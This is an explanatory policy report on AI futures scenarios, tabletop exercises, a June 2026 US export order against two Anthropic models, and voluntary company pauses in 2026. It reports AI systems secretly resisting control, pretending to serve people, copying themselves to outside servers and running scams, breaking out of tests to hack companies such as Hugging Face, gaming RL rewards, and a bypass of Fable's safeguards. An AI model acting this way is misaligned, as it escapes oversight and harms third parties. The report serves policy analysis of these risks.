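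Leicht named the November 2026 midterm elections as a possible turning point. The results are hard to read as a verdict on AI, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms whatever the issue. Comparing candidates from the same party who took different positions on AI in similar districts would be more informative. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. A chamber hostile to AI could then hold hearings and block funding, but it couldn't pass a law alone.

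Opponents of AI can act sooner at the local level, because data centres need land, building permits and electricity. Leicht lists government support for permits and power as one of the conditions for a takeoff. Local limits would slow AI much more before a takeoff than during one. In *AI 2027*, growth in compute drives half of normal progress, so if limits on construction halved that growth, progress would slow by a quarter. Once AI had made algorithmic progress ten times faster, the same limits would slow overall progress by less than 5%. The real effect would be larger, since researchers also need chips for experiments, but still much smaller than before a takeoff.

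Other countries could react more violently than American voters. Leicht warns that a country might resort to sabotage or war if it expected AI to destroy its economy and saw no plan to share the benefits. He cites Germany, which escalated the 1914 crisis partly because it feared Russia's growing industrial and military strength. Offering such countries access to AI might reduce the danger, but export controls on chips do the opposite.

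### Who feels the change first

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and the Citrini scenario imply different politics because they differ on how quickly AI will affect people outside AI companies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, change reaches one industry at a time, so regulators can learn from early failures and unions can negotiate. In the Citrini scenario, many workers and borrowers get into trouble at once, and voters demand action before officials know what would work. The speed of AI research is a second source of political pressure.

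| AI research | Adoption | Who feels the change first | Likely politics | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Workers in a few industries | Ordinary laws for each industry | *AI as Normal Technology* |
| Slow | Fast | Office workers and their lenders | Elections fought over jobs and benefits | Citrini |
| Fast | Slow | AI companies and a few officials | Decisions made in secret by small groups | *AI 2027* |
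| Fast | Fast | Nearly everyone | Protests and emergency laws during a race | The scenario of competing AIs |

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect politics to stay ordinary even if AI research moved fast, as long as adoption stayed slow. The AI Futures Project considers fast research with slow adoption especially dangerous, because the public would see little reason to intervene while a company or government gained enormous power.

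An early shock to jobs would at least alert the public while people still ran the police, the army and the courts. But voters who had lost their jobs would probably ask first for income support, taxes on AI companies or protection from automation. These measures could ease a recession without stopping a company from training a dangerous model.

American voters also elect a new Congress only every two years. If a wave of layoffs began in early 2027, they would have to wait until November 2028 to vote anyone out. In *AI 2027*, the committee's decision on whether to keep using Agent-4 comes in October 2027, more than a year before that election.

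## Scenario sets and tabletop exercises for policymakers

Governments have to plan for AI now without knowing how fast research or adoption will be. Some planners therefore write several scenarios and let officials test one policy against all of them. Others run tabletop exercises, where people play the governments and companies, and watch what they decide.

### Five British futures for 2030

GO-Science published its latest scenario set in June 2026, replacing one developed in 2023. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that good models are easy to get. A high score for security means that people control AI well and limit its misuse.

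| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

- In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of compute and good data, and AI investments lose value. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff, while China narrows the American lead.
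- In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses save money, criminals automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and operators sometimes lose control of an AI altogether.
- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise it and unemployment stays stable. Dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards.
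- In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but companies use it to replace staff, and only half of those replaced find new work. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves Britain.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks from 2029. The leading AI secretly resists human control, and officials who fear losing a race have already connected it to critical systems.

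Even a capability score of 1 means AI far more capable than that of 2026. GO-Science leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can add their own policies. It also doesn't estimate how likely each future is.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same level of AI capability but opposite scores for cooperation, so in this set more capable AI doesn't by itself make countries race. GO-Science thinks more capable AI could start an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating. Poor security could also lead governments to cooperate, as the incidents in Augmented Growth do.

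But even a 5 for cooperation means, by definition, that countries agree on common standards while still competing and building military AI. In Augmented Growth, compliance is only partial, and governments suspect each other of cheating. No scenario has governments jointly keeping AI below a fixed capability level, so an official who wanted to prepare for something like Plan A would have to write that scenario separately.

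In Take-Off, American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, and China has nationalised its AI sector. Tension is as high as in the Cold War, because even a small lead could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack. The American government uses the best AI first, its Five Eyes allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

The GO-Science set also lacks a future that combines very fast research with slow adoption, a combination that appears in *AI 2027*. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI spreads further, though it admits that this could be wrong.

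Departments can also miss cases when they choose scenarios from the set. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed advanced AI and worked with the last three scenarios, which all score 4 or 5 for adoption. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals to be among the slowest places to adopt AI.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. Each scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has two endings.

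| Scenario | What separates the endings | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether one last, enormous training run succeeds | AI stays limited but useful | A rival publishes a similar model, and outsiders remove its safeguards |
| Big AI | How far American limits on open models reach, and whether Europe has a strong AI company | European and open models give customers a choice | American companies pressure the EU by threatening to leave |
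| Diplomacy | Whether alignment research succeeds | A treaty licenses advanced AI | The US and China return to competing through classified projects |
| Arms race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | War, with strikes on data centres | A nuclear standoff and a fragile truce |
| Take-off | Whether the AIs only pretend to serve people | Abundance, with people less and less in charge | The AIs take over |

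In the Take-off scenario, AI rapidly improves itself. In mid-2026, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic work at the leading American companies, but a compute shortage limits the overall speedup to 1.5 times. Two years later, the fictional FrontierAI and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, have automated nearly all their research.

The American president worries about the power building up inside FrontierAI, but he doesn't seize the company and instead offers it government contracts and fewer legal obstacles if it sells its best model to the public. FrontierAI's chief executive resists until the AI persuades him. UnboundAI, afraid of American dominance, then publishes the weights of two versions of its own superintelligent AI. Terrorists use one of them to make a virus, and intelligence agencies only just prevent an epidemic.

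The president's remedy for concentrated power leads to a release that nobody can undo. He could have negotiated limits on open models with China before he pushed FrontierAI to sell, but the two governments already distrusted each other.

In Big AI, the corporate consolidation scenario, five American companies dominate, although their AI speeds up research by only about half and still needs human supervision. Businesses depend on them so heavily that in the darker ending, a threat to withdraw could cripple Europe's economy. Ajeya Cotra describes companies gaining power through an intelligence explosion, but the companies in Big AI get their leverage from ordinary market dominance. Their power is narrower, since they can punish a government by withdrawing but can't command its army.

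Özcan and colleagues write that their analysis identifies "key decision points" for policymakers, and name three areas of concern: weak international coordination, new safety risks and concentrated control. The points where the endings diverge are more specific, but several of them, such as whether a training run succeeds or whether an AI is secretly misaligned, are not things policymakers can decide.

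The more useful decisions come earlier in the stories. In Diplomacy, an AI named Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer shuts the copies down. The scare leads to a summit and shared funding for alignment research. In 2029 a cautious company asks Washington and Beijing to ban more capable models, including models used only inside companies. Instead, the two governments agree to stop public releases but let internal development continue.

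That deal is easier to verify, because anyone can see a release. But the race continues in secret, and in the worse ending, safety researchers abroad can no longer study the models they are trying to make safe. A government that restricts releases could reduce this harm by giving trusted outside researchers access, though American officials in the story hesitate to do so because they fear exposing military abilities.

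Arms race contains the clearest refusal of a pause, when China proposes a joint pause on military AI in July 2028 and the United States turns it down because it can't check whether China is complying. A month later, in both endings, China moves against Taiwan. Better means of inspection would have removed the United States' stated reason for refusing, but its real reason may have been that it was ahead.

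### From hundreds of combinations to five stories

Planners build such a set by listing the factors that could change the outcome, combining them in every possible way and discarding the combinations that make no sense. For its 2023 edition, GO-Science gave five uncertainties two extreme values each, which made 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

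The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they follow largely from AI's level of autonomy. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, or whether one developer leads by a year or more. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

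Its researchers then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that couldn't plausibly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, so a single judgement can shape the whole set. The researchers sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups and developed the most relevant into stories.

They ruled out several pairs, including an arms race between the United States and China without AI that greatly speeds up research. They argued that governments wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority unless it sped up research that much. But governments can race because they expect an advantage, even if they never get it. In GO-Science's Open Frontier, progress slows, yet the world still splits into American and Chinese blocs, cyberattacks escalate, and conflict in East Asia cuts off the supply of chips.

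The researchers excluded other futures because they were less useful to policymakers. One was a world in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, which the researchers said they didn't consider unlikely. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to its 2026 edition to balance risks with opportunities. The share of good or bad endings in a set therefore reflects its designers' purposes and isn't a forecast.

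A policy's chance of success depends on how likely each scenario is. If a policy works in four futures out of five, but the fifth has a 60% chance of happening, the policy has a 40% chance of success, not 80%. Testing a policy against a set of scenarios shows where it would fail, but officials still have to judge how likely those scenarios are.

A single dated story shows in more detail than a scenario set how one event leads to another. A reader of *AI 2027* can see who votes in October, what they know and how long their lead is, and can dispute each point. GO-Science mostly describes the state of the world in 2030, so its Take-Off scenario doesn't identify which official could have stopped the AI from gaining control of critical systems. But a set lets readers see which conclusions hold when the technology differs between scenarios.

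Agreement among several scenario sets would be stronger evidence if different people had written them independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations. In its Arms race scenario, as in *AI 2027*, China delays stealing American model weights because it may get only one chance, and about 200 people know the secret of the American project. GO-Science's Take-Off also has a leaked memo about a deceptive AI. These similarities may reflect good reasoning, but they probably also reflect a small group of people reading each other's work.

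### What players do

A written scenario contains only the moves its writers thought of, but players in a tabletop exercise have to respond to opponents with different goals. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game of this kind, players lead governments and AI companies through years of AI development, and facilitators work out the consequences of their choices.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was repeatedly critical, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction. The interests of companies and their governments were also hard to reconcile.

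The AI Futures Project's exercises also often produce bargains, so players in both sets of games negotiate rather than simply race until someone wins. The agreement then depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

These results are useful warnings but weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because they are facilitators' impressions of 43 games, not a controlled experiment. Even if the games were independent, an outcome that never occurred in them could still have a probability of up to about 7% per game (at 95% confidence). That bound would apply only to games with the same rules and similar players.

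The results of a tabletop exercise depend partly on its rules, which determine how fast AI improves, how often spies succeed and whether inspectors detect violations. If the rules make a small lead decisive, sensible players will race, and we learn only that they understood the rules. Designers could learn more by running the same crisis at two speeds, with similar players, and comparing the decisions. A difference would suggest that speed itself affects how people behave, at least in an exercise.

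Players also differ from the people they represent. Those who give up a day for a game about AI probably already think it important, whereas a real president might not. The British government's *Futures Toolkit* advises organisers of futures exercises to involve as diverse a group as possible and to consider the people their work will affect. An exercise about secret AI projects is likely to include few of those people.

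Players in a tabletop exercise can't lose a real election, fortune or city. Some may therefore take risks out of curiosity, while others may cooperate because they think the organisers want to teach cooperation. These biases have opposite effects, so organisers can't correct for them by assuming that real leaders would be more cautious.

According to Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but tools for exploring it can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language. A game can still reveal a flaw in a plan, because it takes only one player to show that a treaty can be evaded. Officials who have argued over a simulated request to shut down a data centre would at least know whom to contact if they received a real one.

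### Europe and other countries without a frontier company

The United States, China and their companies have most of the power in the scenarios and most of the players' roles. The two sets give other countries more attention than *AI 2027* does because Europeans wrote both for their own policymakers.

In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, Europe does best when progress is slow. In the Plateau scenario, it catches up by building on open models while American investment dries up. In the better ending of Big AI, Europe has a company whose models rival the American ones at most popular tasks, so European customers can switch providers when an American company carries out a threat to leave Europe. The same threat is much more effective when Europe has no such company.

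Control over part of the chip supply helps Europe less than it might. In Arms race, the United States uses its export rules to stop European companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China, without warning the EU. The president of the European Commission retaliates by hinting publicly at the secret American AI project. Washington then threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements. Europe also makes equipment the Americans need, but using that leverage would risk losing the AI its own businesses rely on and the remaining American support for Ukraine.

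Europe gains more influence when the great powers need a third party they both accept. In the ending with a truce, the EU helps organise inspections of data centres and chip factories. It argues that it can't monitor AI it doesn't understand, and wins permission to build its own advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision. This is a plausible way to gain influence, but it becomes available only after a nuclear standoff.

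In one scenario, Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates international research, and the EU pledges 35% of the compute in its new public data centres to AI safety. Both contributions are valuable, even though neither comes from the leading developer. But when the US and China agree to restrict their best models, they negotiate the terms between themselves.

GO-Science describes a choice for Britain between different kinds of dependence on foreign AI. Open Frontier makes middle powers less reliant on the United States, but Chinese systems become the standard in most other regions and bring their own security risks. In Transformation Economy, a country's access to the best AI can depend on its political alignment. Something similar actually happened in June 2026, when an American order cut allies off from two Anthropic models. In the scenario, British tax revenue also falls as unemployment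 rises, so the government has less money to build the alternative it needs.

Other allied governments have begun similar planning. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the work behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI on what advanced AI could mean for national and global security.

A faster takeoff leaves such countries less time to use whatever they have. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, and it does not cover much of what the scenarios describe, including defence and job losses. New data centres and chip factories also take years to build. The same analysis suggests that serious international cooperation may become possible only after an incident frightens political leaders. A country that wanted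 to host inspections or test models after such an incident would need to have trained its experts beforehand.

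## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, within five hours. In the scenarios, a president shuts down an AI project during a race with China. The real order followed a disputed security flaw and targeted a company already fighting the government over military contracts.

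### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and on 24 February 2026 it gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Anthropic kept its limits, and on 27 February President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

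Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) dates the formal decision to 3 March, while ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) places the designation in February. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in defence work.

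Hegseth had issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in California set one aside because the law behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. That law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge said the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

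The September ruling keeps the ban on defence work in force, although other federal agencies may still use Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. An army has good reason to avoid a supplier whose product might refuse an order. But every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could expose any of them to the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) also expects that the government could use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions hinder it.

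### From launch to shutdown in four days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards that block help with cyberattacks, among other things. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Officials already distrusted how Anthropic chose those partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. The *Washington Post* reported that one was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable launched.

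Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he brought it up on a call about something else, but a source in Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House* (2026) says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

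| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy raises Amazon's findings with the White House and the treasury secretary |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to decide on a response |
| Friday, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export directive |
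| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| Friday 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

During Friday's calls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated the demand as a misunderstanding and defended the safeguards. The officials had asked the National Security Agency to check Amazon's findings and thought they had proof.

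### The government's fear and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, explained the government's concern in a statement quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026). He called Fable "Mythos with guardrails" and said that if the guardrails failed, Mythos's hacking abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them. According to Sacks, as relayed by Saunders in *AIPolitics 21*, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly used export controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

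Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the process. The company said the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the bypass had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It wanted any power to block a model to come from a law with a fair and transparent procedure. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that two days earlier the company had itself called for the government to have such a power.

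Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic says each could do the most worrying thing that Amazon had got Fable to do. The company ran these tests itself, but outsiders can repeat them because most of the models are publicly available.

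Anthropic has the better case, judging by what the bypass exposed. But officials were also worried about the next bypass, and Anthropic's own statement supports that concern. The company said that someone will probably find a way past all of Fable's safeguards eventually. If that risk justifies withdrawing Fable, it justifies withdrawing any public model with the same abilities. Anthropic warned that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases. An official told Axios that the administration would expect to clear any model at Mythos's level or above.

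### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without publishing a rule or holding a hearing. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States.

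The second requirement relies on the "deemed export" rule. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A chip designer in California, for instance, may need a licence before showing certain blueprints to a foreign colleague. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents but covers a company's other foreign employees.

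Unlike chip designers, who know who their colleagues are, Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users. Many people also used the models through other companies' software, without an Anthropic account. The order took effect immediately and breaking it could bring criminal penalties, so Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models stayed online.

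The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, and someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

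The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the same regulations exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. The letter also cites a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applies it to every foreigner.

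### Allies lose access

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the directive took it away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also shut out AI safety institutes outside the United States and foreign organisations that were using Mythos to defend their systems. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

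Tom's Hardware reported that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a wake-up call, and that some described access to frontier AI as critical infrastructure. A European Commission spokesman said that no solution should be "discriminatory against partners", according to Grenada Chronicle. The G7 countries met privately that week and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" the most advanced models. At the same summit, Amodei urged leaders not to diverge in how they regulate AI.

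A trusted-partner scheme would make access more predictable for member countries, but the US government would still decide which countries could join. Interconnects expects the order to push governments and businesses towards open models, which nobody can switch off remotely. That would protect them from future orders, but it would also put capable models beyond the reach of any safety order, including one that allies supported.

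### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Press reports said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Officials eventually demanded less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called both extraordinarily strong.

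On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners", all American, use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

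Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them, and a share of its compute. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with government testers. But the department gained a say in future releases that no statute gave it, in exchange for withdrawing an order that might not have survived in court. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still consulting officials about which foreign partners could have Mythos.

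### A request instead of an order

On the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at the government's request, having shared their names with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. A person familiar with the June order had already described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to defy the White House afterwards. OpenAI may have had its own security reasons for limiting the release, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

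The formal rules remain much weaker than this. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, but they may decline. Neither September's voluntary accord nor any law since has made the rules binding. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a control with technical thresholds, so companies would know in advance which models it covers.

Chatham House criticises the government for changing its approach so often, which confuses investors and undermines cooperation with allies. A published threshold would help with both problems, but it could be out of date within months, and companies might design models to fall just below it.

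### How far the order reached

The administration acted much faster than the governments in the scenarios, with the shutdown coming about a day after Jassy's warning. The president in *AI 2027* repeatedly puts off decisions about OpenBrain, partly because his advisers like the company. Anthropic had few such supporters. Sacks had accused it of fear-mongering, and in August the California judge found that the Pentagon had punished it for criticising the government. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and its chief executive sat beside the president at the G7 summit. The June order is therefore weak evidence of whether an administration would stop a company it favoured.

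The government also acted on limited knowledge. Anthropic had told officials several times about the coming launch, and a source close to the company says they didn't object. They changed their minds after a report from Amazon, which could test Fable because Anthropic had released it. If a company kept its best AI for its own research, as OpenBrain does, no customer or competitor could test it and warn the White House.

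An export order could still disrupt secret research, because the deemed-export rule applies to a company's foreign staff. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the two models for two weeks, and many of its workers were born abroad. During an intelligence explosion, losing access to the company's best AI would badly slow the foreign researchers. But their American colleagues could keep working, and the order did not require Anthropic to stop training new models.

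Courts played no visible part in ending the order. A software company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In the Pentagon dispute, the final ruling in California came 177 days after the formal designation, and the appeals court ruled after 206. A judge can suspend an order sooner, but still needs enough information to assess a secret threat. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly but had no power to reverse the order.

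Anthropic and the government negotiated the models' return, and both needed a deal. Anthropic was losing sales as it prepared to list its shares. The government needed the company's engineers to repair the safeguards, and it had its own uses for Mythos. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic staff help the National Security Agency use the model against foreign targets, while the Pentagon fights the company in court.

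Taking over Anthropic would have been far harder than stopping a release. A letter and a threat of prosecution were enough to remove Fable, because the company ran the model on servers it could switch off and chose to obey. The government didn't have to seize weights or keep unwilling researchers at work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply AI without its two limits. Cancelling business with the company and applying the supply-chain label could restrict who used its product, but couldn't make the staff build a different one.

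Commentators disagreed about the value of being able to stop a release. Tyler Cowen, an economist who sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, wrote in June that the government had crossed a line and that such moves "could cripple AI progress" in America and around the world. He thought it debatable how dangerous Fable would be with its safeguards partly bypassed, and noted that Anthropic could obey a rule about foreigners only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Schneier (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that stopping one model wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, and that a real solution would need collective action that isn't possible now.

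The events of the 18 days fit Schneier's view better. Anthropic launched another model, Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended, and a US order could not have taken Kimi offline. Cowen's concern is more serious if the government issues such orders regularly. Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted by Willison (2026), explains that a company recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day ban takes up about 15% of it. If AI progress became ten times faster and competitors caught up ten times sooner, the period would last about 12 days, which is shorter than the ban.

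## Companies that paused on their own in 2026

The June export order kept Anthropic's best public model offline for 18 days. From July to September, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work without being ordered to, and neither could be sure its rivals would do the same.

When one company stops alone, everyone shares the benefit, but only that company bears the losses. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance per month of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is then 4.9% a month. If one company stops, the chance falls only to 3.9%, and that company loses a month of research and perhaps some customers. If all five stop, the risk disappears and none falls behind the others.

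In February 2026, for much the same reason, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Anthropic argued against one developer pausing by itself to add safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the top companies are only a few months apart, that exception could cover nearly every case. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because the policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

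Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, and so did OpenAI.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) doesn't name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers if the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then decided case by case what else could resume.

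It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In RL, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it sometimes finds that cheating or causing damage also earns the reward. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic named their RL environments as a source of the problem, so it made sense to stop that stage of training first.

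OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August, when it announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The company slowed Astra's development and release, although the model had played no part in the breach. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

The longest halt affected OpenAI's largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra. According to its technical report on the breach, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It restarted the run on 28 August, so the halt lasted at most 39 days.

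OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller training runs and evaluations that continued throughout the pause. The company moved safety research to the new secure systems before other work. It did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

OpenAI describes the delays and expense as great, and some of the expense is permanent. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If those models used half of a company's compute, monitoring would use another 10% of the total. Over a year, that would equal 36 days of the company's compute, compared with 14 days for a two-week halt to everything. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that compute for research.

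On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, but judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but they at least measured the behaviour that had caused the trouble. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing it down.

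### Anthropic's halted tests and training

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in another company's test environment had given them access to the internet. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, in which the testers had intentionally given the model internet access.

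According to OODA Loop, Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. It also paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August its own tests were running again and most RL had resumed, although some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo noted that the company gave no date for restarting the outside tests.

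Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped building new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) links these changes to the pauses, but Gizmodo reports that the transfers began in early April, long before the company disclosed the incidents.

Stopping a test that might go wrong protects outsiders, but it doesn't slow the model's development, and the company learns less about what it is building. Learning less was a serious problem for Anthropic because, by its own account, its checks before release had failed to reveal misalignment this severe. OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it stopped evaluations that used tools.

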